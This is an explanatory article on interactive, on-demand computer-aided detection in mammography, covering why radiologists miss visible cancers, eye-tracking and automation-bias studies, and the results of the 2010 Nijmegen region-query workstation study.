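# Interactive on-demand computer-aided detection in mammography and radiology

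## How computer findings reach the radiologist, and why visible cancers are missed

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that locates suspicious regions in a medical image. The term covers both the systems radiologists began using in the 1990s and today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Usually the software marks its findings on the image automatically. Interactive, or on-demand, CAD hides them until the radiologist requests them. The radiologist may click one location to see only the software's finding there (a region query), or press a button to see every mark at once (an on-request display). Some research systems instead respond to a click by showing similar past cases. Most of the work concerns mammography, the X-ray imaging of the breast. The case for hiding the marks rests on how radiologists read mammograms and why they miss visible cancers.

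### Reading a screening mammogram

A screening examination normally includes two views of each breast, one from top to bottom (craniocaudal) and one at an angle from the side (mediolateral oblique). Overlapping tissue in a single image can hide a lesion or look like one, and the second view helps show whether a lesion is present. The radiologist looks for masses, distorted tissue patterns, asymmetries between the breasts and clusters of calcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium that appear white. The radiologist also compares the images with any earlier mammograms, because a finding that has not changed is less worrying. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, or to leave her in routine screening. Most European programmes have two radiologists read each examination, while the United States mostly relies on one.

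*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Nijmegen, gives figures for the Dutch programme, which screened 874,391 women in 2024 and recalled 20,002 of them (2.3%). Of those recalled, 6,303 had breast cancer. About 2,200 more women a year are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a negative result. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, is therefore about 74%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall, is above 98%.

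Some of those 2,200 cancers were invisible at screening or had not yet grown. When radiologists review the earlier images, they find some visible sign in 17% to 58% of interval cancers (those that are found between screening rounds), and they class 14% to 35% as missed. The ranges are wide because visibility in hindsight is a subjective judgement. Applied to the 2,200 Dutch cancers, the 14% to 35% range would mean roughly 300 to 770 missed cancers a year.

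### Search, recognition and decision errors

In 1978 Kundel and colleagues, who studied chest X-rays, proposed classifying missed cancers by the reader's eye movements. In a search error, the reader never looks at the cancer. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it too briefly to register anything suspicious. In a decision error, the reader examines the cancer and judges it harmless. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that about 30% of missed lung nodules were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

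*What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed figures on why readers miss cancers in mammograms. The researchers tracked the eyes of 17 readers, including six breast specialists and seven trainees, as they viewed 80 single-view mammograms, 60 of which contained a cancerous mass. A miss was a search error if the reader's eyes never landed inside the mass's outline or within 1.5 degrees of its centre. If they did, it was a recognition error when total viewing time was under 480 milliseconds and a decision error when it was longer. Of all misses, 34% were search errors, 27% recognition errors and 39% decision errors. A click anywhere ended the trial, so readers who clicked on a harmless spot had no chance to find the cancer afterwards. Without those trials, 25% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 50% decision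 errors. Krupinski reported the same proportions for expert mammogram readers in 1996, but from only eight missed cancers.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The readers worked on a small laptop screen, with one view and no earlier images, and three in four cases contained cancer. The time limit is a convention, which *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives as 600 milliseconds for the early chest X-ray work. Readers can also look near a mass without processing it. Wolfe and colleagues found that when a reader's eyes rested less than 2 degrees from the mass, they moved to it within the next three jumps only about a third of the time. Still, the broad result holds across studies. A 2019 review by Gandomkar and Mello-Thoms, *Visual search in breast imaging*, reports that 70% of missed lesions had attracted the radiologist's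 visual attention.

Data without eye tracking are harder to interpret. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, analysed British test sets that about 700 readers completed in each round. Readers missed 16% of the malignant cases, reporting 11.45% as normal and 4.12% as benign. They may have reported a case as normal because they did not see the cancer, or because they looked at a faint density and dismissed it.

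The balance may differ in three-dimensional imaging, where the reader scrolls through a stack of slices. Wu and Wolfe suspect that search errors gain ground there, and cite a finding that radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue in CT scans. In breast tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, missed masses were mainly recognition errors, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*

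### From image to scored regions

A CAD program takes a digital image or a scan of the film and picks out regions with suspicious features. Older programs relied on features that people had defined, whereas AI systems learn patterns from large collections of images. The program then gives each region a suspicion score, which in most AI products is a number from 1 to 100. The whole examination usually gets the score of its most suspicious region, and some products convert this score into a category such as low, intermediate or elevated.

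Someone must then set the display threshold, the suspicion score above which the program can show a region. Lowering it includes more cancers but also more false marks. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, used a commercial system set to detect about 85% of masses, with 1.5 false mass marks per four-film examination. It was set to detect 98% of calcifications, with 1.0 false marks per examination. At those settings, a radiologist would see about 2,500 false marks in 1,000 examinations. At the Dutch detection rate, screening would find cancer in about seven of those 1,000 women.

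Hiding the marks changes this trade-off, because a false region doesn't affect the reader until they click on it. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) describes the first region-query workstation, which could therefore work with an average of two false mass regions per image, about five times the rate that Gilbert's readers faced.

### Four ways to show the result

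Software can show the radiologist the same scored regions in several ways. Here, a "prompt" is a mark that the software displays without the radiologist asking about that location.

| Design | What the reader sees | Errors it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts after the read | All marks, once an unaided reading is complete | Search and recognition errors; decision errors if the reader reverses a judgement |
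| Concurrent display | All marks, from the moment the examination opens | All three types |
| On-request display | All marks, when the reader presses a button | All three types, but only if the reader presses it |
| Region query | The finding at one clicked location, if there is one | Decision errors; recognition errors only if a brief look leads to a click |

In theory, concurrent display has the widest reach, but the reader no longer searches independently, which can lead to two kinds of bias. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, including by treating the absence of a mark as a sign that there is no cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study in which readers' sensitivity for cancers that an AI system had failed to mark was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first piece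 of information influence a later judgement. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) lists it, as fixation on an initial impression, among the causes of missed lesions. When marks are already on the screen, that impression may come from the software.

A region query does not address search errors. If the proportions that Wolfe and colleagues measured hold in practice, 39% to 50% of missed masses are decision errors, which a query could help correct, along with any recognition errors the reader happens to click on. This is an upper limit, because the software must also have found the cancer and the reader must believe the score.

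### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how readily a reader recalls women. A cautious reader recalls more women, finds more cancers and raises more false alarms without being any better at telling women with cancer from women without it. To separate skill from caution, researchers ask readers to score each examination, then move the cut-off for recall from strict to lax. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

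A weakness of the AUC in detection studies is that a reader gets credit for recalling a woman with cancer even if the reason was a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. The localization version, the LROC curve, counts a cancer as found only if the reader marks the right place, which in the 2010 workstation study meant within 2 centimetres of the true location.

Much of either curve covers false-positive rates, such as 40%, that are too high for screening. The Dutch recall 2.3% of women and the Americans about 10%, so screening studies often measure only the area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 10%.

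Take an invented reader who correctly locates 10% of cancers with no false positives, 30% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 40% at a rate of 10%. Straight lines between these points enclose two strips:

- from 0 to 5%: 0.05 × (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.0100
- from 5% to 10%: 0.05 × (0.30 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.0175

The partial area is 0.0275. Dividing it by the width of the interval, 0.10, gives the reader's mean sensitivity over the range that matters, 27.5%. Another reader might score 0%, 10% and 30% at the same three points but overtake the first at higher false-positive rates. The two readers might then have identical full areas, even though the second reader's mean sensitivity over this range is only 12.5%.

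### From prompts to queries

Early commercial CAD showed its prompts after the radiologist had read the images. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, the reader first noted any abnormalities unaided, then called up the marks and went back to the places they indicated. The marks were meant to add recalls, never to cancel one. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, showed why this rule matters. In 304 readings of cancers that the software had left unmarked, radiologists reported a suspicion 77 times on their own and 31 times with CAD. Their analysis kept every recall from the unaided reading, so CAD could raise sensitivity but not lower it. Calculated this way, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and recalls of women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

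Radiologists came to value prompts for calcifications much more than prompts for masses, partly because CAD is more accurate on calcifications. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* describes a study of 202 proven lesions in which CAD detected 90% of calcifications, 61% of masses and 44% of architectural distortions. It marked most calcifications in both views but 65% of masses in only one, so a reader may wonder whether the mark is just overlapping tissue. Another reason is that prompts help readers notice lesions they have overlooked. If a reader has already looked at a mass and judged it benign, a mark in the same place adds little, especially when dozens of similar marks have turned out to be false.

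Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, measured how often radiologists ignore correct CAD prompts. Eight radiologists read 300 film examinations with and without CAD. In 66 of them a radiologist had missed a cancer in ordinary practice; the other 234 were normal. On average the readers ignored 71% of the correct prompts. With CAD, sensitivity rose by 9.9% and recalls by 12.1%. Both increases are relative; early results that Diagnostic Imaging reported from a 2006 conference put sensitivity at 58% without CAD and 64% with it. A measure of overall accuracy that accounts for false alarms rose only from 0.641 to 0.659, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.06). CAD may have done little more than make readers somewhat more willing to recall patients.

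Readers had reason to be sceptical, because the set produced about 600 false prompts and a reader who dismissed a prompt was usually right. According to the conference report, readers were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt if CAD had marked the cancer in only one of the two views in which it was visible. The 71% also applies to cancers that one radiologist had already missed. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers recalled 82% of the cancers that had a prompt in the right place, but the original screening had also caught two-thirds of those.

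A 2011 American study of 1.6 million film mammograms found that CAD prompts lowered specificity without improving cancer detection, according to Radiology Today.

By then a group in Nijmegen had evidence that the scores were worth more than the prompts. In 2003 Nico Karssemeijer and colleagues took 500 examinations from the Dutch programme, half of them normal, and had ten radiologists rate every finding they noticed. The radiologists saw no CAD marks. Afterwards the researchers combined each rating with the software's output at the same location, which amounts to a weighted average:

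combined score = w × reader's score + (1 − w) × software's score

In the 2010 workstation paper's version of the method, the software's score is zero wherever it has no region. Suppose a reader rates a harmless density 45 and a cancer 40, while the software has no region at the density and scores the cancer 80. Averaging the two scores with equal weights lowers the density to 22.5 and raises the cancer to 60, so the cancer now ranks above the density.

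AuntMinnie's *CAD mass markers aid in reduction of mammographic interpretation errors* reports that this averaging raised mean sensitivity by 7.0 percentage points, from 39.4% for single reading, and that even the best radiologists improved. Independent double reading raised it by 10.5 points. The averaging method ignored every region that the reader had not reported, so the gain came from better judgements about regions the radiologists had already found, not from pointing out overlooked cancers. For the same reason, the software's false marks elsewhere did no harm.

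This calculation was done after the readings, and a radiologist at work might not weigh the software's score as consistently as a formula does. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* also reports that the developers did not expect clinics to accept a formula that altered a radiologist's ratings. For that reason, they built a workstation on which readers click on a suspicious area, see the software's score for it, and combine that score with their own judgment.

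## What marks shown without request do to judgement and visual search

Software that responds only when a reader queries a region cannot help with cancers the reader overlooks, so this design makes sense only if unrequested marks cause harm. Researchers have looked for that harm in the decisions readers make when the software is wrong and in how readers' eyes move across the image.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

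In a British trial of CAD prompts, 50 film readers each read 180 examinations with and without the software. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how readers behaved when the software was wrong. Because CAD had missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, the study used a new set of 60 examinations, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, placed marks only in the wrong areas for 11, and made no marks at all for the other 9.

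Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with CAD. The films hung on a light box, the marks were on a paper printout, and the readers were told to study the films first. Their sensitivity was only 52%. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers gave the same films, without CAD, to 19 other readers, who reached 68%.

| Type of examination | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
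|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers in examinations without marks. Six of these 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, judging by a later review by experienced readers. Excluding them raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with CAD and 54% without it, so the gap remains.

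However, the readers were not randomly assigned to use CAD, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The readers without CAD also did nine points better on the correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped the other group. That difference could be due to chance. If it instead arose because the CAD group was less ready to recall women, missing marks would explain about 16 of the 25 points in the third row.

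Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect. Readers who saw no marks may have stopped searching too early, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as a reason to dismiss it. In the second case, they were using CAD to judge findings as well as to locate them. CAD's makers had not intended it for judging findings, but the Nijmegen group later designed region queries for that purpose.

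Either habit would have been reasonable, because each 60-examination set in the original trial had included 6 to 11 unmarked normal examinations and only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had nine unmarked cancers, yet four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the prompts more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

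### How eye tracking measures independent search

To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need to know where the reader looked. A search is independent if the software does not affect where the reader looks, for how long, or when the reader stops. Researchers cannot observe independence directly, so they compare eye movements recorded with and without the software.

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes the equipment in one such study. Two infrared lights in front of the screen illuminate the reader's eyes, and a camera records the reflections, which reveal the point on the screen where the reader is looking. The eyes alternate between rapid jumps and short pauses called fixations, during which they take in detail. Three measurements matter most:

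- Coverage is the share of the breast that the reader fixated. Researchers draw a circle around each fixation, often with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle (about 2.6 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away), and add up the area inside the circles.
- Time to first fixation is how long the reader takes to reach the cancer. If marks steer the search, it should fall.
- Lesion fixation time is the total time the reader's eyes rest on or near the cancer.

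Coverage depends on the size of the screen and on the circle the researchers choose, so it is useful for comparing conditions within a study but not for comparing studies. The findings of Wolfe and colleagues suggest that it also overstates what the reader has taken in.

In 2012 Drew and colleagues found that people searching with CAD covered a smaller area than people searching without it. Klein and colleagues found that CAD improved performance but reduced eye movements and search time. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues point out in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) that the earlier work mostly involved older software or observers who were not radiologists. Their study in Nijmegen tested screening radiologists with a current AI system.

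### The Nijmegen eye-tracking study

Twelve Dutch radiologists with 4 to 32 years of screening experience read 150 examinations, half of which contained cancer, first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara, a commercial AI system. When a radiologist opened an examination, the screen automatically showed its examination-level category (low, intermediate, medium-high or very high). The marks and their suspicion scores appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button.

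With AI, the radiologists' mean AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and all 12 improved. When the researchers gave credit only for cancers marked in the right place, the mean AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.93. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.46). The software alone had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists' mean with its help.

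| Measurement | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Coverage of the breast | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Lesion fixation time | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

With AI, radiologists spent less time on examinations in the low category (20.1 seconds, down from 25.1) and more on those in the medium-high category (47.2 seconds, up from 36.7), a shift that the average reading time does not show. Gommers told RSNA that a low score probably reassured the radiologists, while a high one led them to look again more carefully. AI might therefore save time overall in ordinary screening, where most examinations are low-risk.

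Misses fell from 165 to 115 across 900 readings of cancers. The researchers classed a miss as a search error if the reader never fixated within 3 degrees of the lesion's edge, a recognition error if the reader looked there for less than one second, and a decision error if the reader looked for longer. Their percentages correspond to roughly 11 fewer search errors, 26 fewer recognition errors and 13 fewer decision errors. The change in the proportions of these errors could be due to chance. If it is real, about three-quarters of the improvement came from cancers that unaided readers had not looked at or had looked at only briefly, and a region query would help little with those.

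### Efficient search or dependence on the marks

Lower coverage and longer looks at cancers may mean that readers searched more efficiently. Experienced radiologists cover less of an image than novices and find more cancers, so AI may have reduced unproductive searching. But readers would have produced the same measurements if they had stopped searching properly wherever the software showed nothing. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

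A reader who depends on the software does well as long as it is right, so only cancers that the software misses can reveal the dependence. In Nijmegen the software was nearly always right, placing 59 of the 75 cancers in the very high category and none in the low one.

The software placed four cancers in the intermediate category, and the radiologists' recalls of these dropped slightly with AI, from 22 to 19 out of 48 readings. One of the four was an ill-defined mass that eight radiologists recalled unaided and only four recalled with AI. The software placed four women without cancer in the medium-high category, and false recalls among them rose from 26 to 29 out of 48. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but both changes were in the direction of the software's error.

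Radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before clicking the button to show the marks and 4.7% afterwards, and they reached the cancers no sooner than they had without AI. Gommers and colleagues infer that readers began with their usual search and turned to the flagged regions only after the click. They suggest that withholding the marks until the reader asks for them may therefore preserve the reader's own search strategy and limit automation bias.

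That inference is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The category was on the screen from the start and could already have affected the search. The 7.5% is also well below the 11.1% that the same radiologists covered in a complete unaided reading. An unaided reading includes time for rechecking and deciding, so some shortfall is expected, but the radiologists may also have clicked before they had finished looking for themselves.

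Another weakness is that the sessions ran in a fixed order, so the radiologists could have benefited from having already seen the images. But they received no feedback, and earlier studies that balanced the order also found that AI improved accuracy. The radiologists also had no previous mammograms for comparison, which made the task harder than real screening.

Marks that are visible from the start can affect search differently. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lung lesions. When a box correctly marked a lesion, their eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that CAD for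 bowel CT scans similarly drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

So marks do not always narrow the search. But the chest X-ray readers always saw the boxes in their first session, and may have read faster and less thoroughly in the second because the images were familiar. In both of these studies, readers looked at the lesion sooner with CAD. In the Nijmegen study, where readers had to press a button to see the marks, they did not. This fits the idea that withholding marks protects the initial search, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

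### When the AI misses a cancer or marks normal tissue

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues in Nottingham tested what happens when AI is wrong by choosing examinations on which it often made mistakes. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations without AI. Six weeks later they read the same examinations with software from Lunit, which displayed every region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked normal tissue in 14 of the 20 examinations without cancer.

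In this set, missing marks did more harm than false marks. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the fall in median sensitivity mentioned above, from 71% to 39%, means that a typical reader found 10 unaided and five or six with AI. For the 14 normal examinations with false marks, median specificity rose with AI from 21% to 39%, or from three correct decisions to five or six.

The rise in specificity is surprising, because readers who followed false marks would have recalled more healthy women. One possible explanation is that a low score beside a mark may have reassured readers that the region was harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman when they read without AI, and two did when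 they read with it.

Another possibility is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second session. This would raise specificity and lower sensitivity even if the AI had no effect. Every reader started without AI, so the study cannot rule this out. But this alone would not explain why, as Hall reports, the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong.

When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, almost certainly when the AI had made false marks. The paper's abstract reports the change for false marks, and a passage Hall quotes from the full paper in *Radiology* describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of them. AuntMinnie instead reports the change for missed cancers.

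Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort, but the rate fell by only about 6%, much less than sensitivity did. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark, which was Alberdi and colleagues' second explanation. The fixation rate isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because it is an average over the whole examination and could hide a larger change near the cancer.

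Individual readers may differ widely in how much they rely on marks. The chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 images that contained a lesion but no boxes. One radiologist identified eight of these as abnormal without the software and only two with it. The other two radiologists improved slightly with the software, from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist who did worse agreed with the software on about 95% of all images, compared with 71% and 77% for the others.

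### What missing marks could cost in practice

The overall effect of visible marks depends on how many cancers the software finds. Suppose it marks a share *s* of the cancers that readers could see. Assistance raises sensitivity by *G* percentage points for those cancers and lowers it by *L* points for the rest. Readers find more cancers overall only if

s × G > (1 − s) × L, which means s > L / (G + L).

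In Nijmegen, sensitivity for cancers in the very high category rose by about 6 points. The loss in Nottingham was 32 points. With these values, the software would have to mark more than 32/38, or 84%, of the cancers for visible marks to do more good than harm. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different readers and products, but it shows how the loss on a fairly small number of unmarked cancers can cancel out a gain on all the others.

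The Nottingham set exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 examinations, far more often than a screening product should be. But it may understate the problem in another, because the readers had little experience with AI, and people who use a reliable system every day may come to trust it more. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna writes that radiologists who are used to good performance might not notice that it has changed after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases.

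The Nottingham researchers advise developers to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds for examinations without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. These aims conflict because, for any given algorithm, a threshold that misses fewer cancers produces more marks. Hiding the marks until a reader asks for them would ease the conflict.

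### Whether searching first protects the reader

None of these studies of radiologists compared marks shown on request with marks shown immediately. The AI sessions in the Nottingham and chest X-ray studies always showed the marks without request, as did Alberdi's study. The Nijmegen study showed them only after readers pressed a button. These studies therefore cannot show that hiding marks until they are requested keeps the search independent. The most direct comparison comes from experiments with students.

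People miss more targets when targets are rare, because they stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory study in which misses rose from 7% to 16% and then 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 10% and 1%. Studies in which half the examinations contain cancer may therefore misrepresent how readers use CAD in screening.

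Kunar showed students 1,000 mammogram images in each condition, 100 of which had a cancer pasted in. CAD marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20 and showed no mark for the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the normal images. In one condition, the marks were visible from the start. In another, students answered first and could then request the marks.

Students missed more cancers when marks appeared only on request (32%) than when marks were visible from the start (26%), but they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). They asked for the marks on only 34% of the images, and hardly more often when a cancer was present. Many false marks could not mislead them because they never saw them, but they also lost the benefit of many correct ones.

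A second experiment always showed the marks after the student's first answer. Students missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks were visible from the start, and false alarms did not increase. Kunar concludes that clinics should show marks this way by default. The improvement came from images on which CAD had marked the wrong place, and the scoring of these images was flawed. Students answered only "present" or "absent", so a student who changed the answer to "present" because of a false mark was credited with finding the cancer. When the mark was correct, students missed more cancers if they saw it later (11% against 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

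Students are also a poor substitute for radiologists. Their first answers took just over a second on average in the second experiment, and the cancers all came from four original cases. Still, the task raises a problem that could affect any design in which help comes later, because people may search less carefully when they know that CAD will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested for this effect in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*. According to Kunar, their non-expert observers covered less of the image on the first look than when they had no CAD.

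Withholding marks at first may therefore keep them from directing where readers look, but still leave the first search less thorough than an unaided one. A later mark can make up for a careless first search only if the software has found the cancer. For unmarked cancers, Kunar found no significant difference between students who searched first and students who saw the software's output from the start.

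## The Nijmegen workstation of 2010: clicking a region to see its score

When Kunar's students asked for help, they saw all of the software's marks on the image. The workstation that Samulski, Hupse, Karssemeijer and colleagues built in Nijmegen allowed only region queries, so readers could never display all the marks at once. The developers wanted to know whether seeing the software's score for each area they had already noticed would help readers judge those areas more accurately.

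### What happened when a reader clicked

A commercial program, Hologic's ImageChecker 8.0, analysed the mammograms on a separate server before the reading session. The workstation received the results along with the images but displayed only the images, with the previous examination in the upper row and the current one below. The reader searched as usual and clicked on anything suspicious. If the software had detected a region at that location, the workstation showed the region's outline and suspicion score, in a colour between red for the most suspicious regions and yellow for the least. Otherwise, nothing appeared. The reader decided whether to report the finding and, if so, rated it from 0 to 100.

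According to *Analysis of Observer Performance Based on Probing Patterns* (Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues, 2008), the software had also analysed the earlier mammograms. A reader could therefore click on the same spot in the previous examination to see whether the software had found anything there.

The scores may have been awkward to use. Readers gave suspicious findings a high score, but in an example from *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, a cancer outlined in red has a software score close to zero, which indicated a high probability of cancer. The colour made the meaning clear, but a reader who wanted to combine the two scores first had to reverse one of them.

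A click that revealed nothing could also influence the reader. The software had no region at 7 of the study's 40 cancers. Readers who clicked on one of these might have taken the empty response to mean the area was harmless, as Alberdi's readers may have done when a doubtful finding had no mark. Hiding the marks does not remove this risk, because readers get the misleading response just when they are unsure. The paper does not report separate results for these seven cancers.

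### Why the software could keep more false regions

Clinics often set prompting systems for masses to show about 0.5 false marks per image. The Nijmegen researchers chose a lower display threshold, which gave an average of two false regions per normal image. Across the 120 examinations in their study, the software produced 546 false regions and 41 true ones. If the workstation had displayed them all as prompts, readers would have had to dismiss about 13 false marks for every correct one.

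The researchers expected that many of these false regions would never appear, because readers saw a region only when they queried its location. They also argued that readers perceive a false region differently when they have asked about that location. In exchange for more false regions, the lower threshold made scores available for more cancers. At this setting, the software had a region at 33 of the 40 cancers in at least one view.

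The plan depended on the scores being informative where readers would click. Karssemeijer (2006) had tested an earlier version of the idea against 15 readers, who each read 500 mammograms. The software alone did worse than any of them, but combining its scores with theirs improved their results. *Computer aided detection of masses in mammograms as decision support* explains that the software's many false positives made it less accurate than the radiologists over whole mammograms. When the analysis included only regions that the radiologists had picked out, the software distinguished cancers from harmless findings about as well as they did.

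The radiologists had in effect filtered out most of the software's mistakes by ignoring the places where it made them. Its scores for the remaining regions could serve as a second opinion, which is useful if the software and the reader tend to make mistakes on different findings. A region query applies the same filter during the reading.

However, the filter lets through the false regions that also look suspicious to a person. Lowering the threshold makes a click on a harmless density more likely to produce an outline. A reader who treats any outline as confirmation will then recall more healthy women, so the benefit depends on readers paying attention to the score and colour.

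### From the pilot to the full study

The first test, reported in *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses* (Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, 2008), was small. Four non-radiologists and two radiologists read 60 cases twice, once with the software and once without. Twenty of the cases contained subtle cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. The readers performed significantly better with the software.

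By December 2008 the group had results from seven readers, which Karssemeijer presented at a radiology conference in Chicago. AuntMinnie reported that mean sensitivity rose from 27.1% to 36.9% for all seven readers, and from 27.4% to 32.7% for the two radiologists among them. These experiments and the 2010 study used similar cases and probably many of the same readers, so they are better seen as stages of one project than as independent confirmations.

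The full study had nine readers: four certified screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms. They read 120 examinations from the Dutch screening programme, of which 80 were normal and 40 contained a malignant mass. The original screening radiologists had missed all 40 masses, although reviewers could see them in retrospect. The readers looked only for masses and distorted tissue, and they knew roughly what proportion of the examinations contained cancer.

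Each reader reviewed the examinations in two batches of 60 and saw each batch twice. The software was available for 30 of the examinations in the first session and for the other 30 in the second. Familiarity with the images should therefore have helped readers about equally with and without the software. The later eye-tracking studies in Nijmegen and Nottingham lacked this safeguard.

The main measure was sensitivity for correctly located cancers, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. The results look low partly because these cancers had already been missed once, and partly because the average includes very strict recall cut-offs. The seven readers in 2008, for example, averaged 36.9% with the software but found 46% of the cancers at a false-positive rate of 10%.

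### Who improved

Mean sensitivity rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it (p = 0.012). The last column of the table gives the results when the researchers instead used a formula to combine the readers' ratings with the software's scores.

| Reader | Without software | With region queries | Change (points) | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologist 1 | 41.1% | 51.3% | +10.2 | 43.3% |
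| Non-radiologist 2 | 35.3% | 51.5% | +16.2 | 41.7% |
| Non-radiologist 3 | 16.0% | 25.9% | +9.9 | 26.3% |
| Non-radiologist 4 | 15.4% | 25.2% | +9.8 | 27.4% |
| Non-radiologist 5 | 18.3% | 41.9% | +23.6 | 26.7% |
| **Non-radiologists' mean** | 25.2% | 39.2% | +14.0 | 33.0% |
| Radiologist 6 | 24.3% | 32.3% | +8.0 | 33.6% |
| Radiologist 7 | 24.8% | 28.8% | +4.0 | 30.2% |
| Radiologist 8 | 30.2% | 25.7% | −4.5 | 37.0% |
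| Radiologist 9 | 20.2% | 30.4% | +10.2 | 30.0% |
| **Radiologists' mean** | 24.9% | 29.3% | +4.4 | 32.7% |

The p-value comes from a test that ranks the nine changes by size, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. Eight readers improved, and the only loss was the second-smallest change. If the software made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. Only three are at least as favourable as the observed one: no losses, a loss only in the smallest change, or a loss only in the second-smallest. Including the same three patterns with gains and losses swapped gives a p-value of 6/512, or 0.012.

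That result is for all nine readers together, and much of the 34.8% average comes from the non-radiologists. For the four radiologists alone, the same test has only 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns and gives p = 6/16, or 0.375. Even if all four had improved, the p-value would have been 0.125. The study therefore can't show whether region queries help radiologists, the intended users.

The two groups performed almost equally well without the software, so the radiologists had about as much room to improve. They may have gained less because they had practised on only 10 to 30 cases, while the non-radiologists had practised on 60. Presenting the interim results, Karssemeijer told the conference that the non-radiologists had benefited much more but had also had much more training. The radiologists may also have been less willing to change their minds, or the difference may be due to chance. Karssemeijer,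 Samulski and Kallenberg reported in *Effectiveness of an Interactive CAD System for Mammographic Mass Detection* that the two radiologists performed about as well as the non-radiologists on the 60 cases that both groups had read by 2008.

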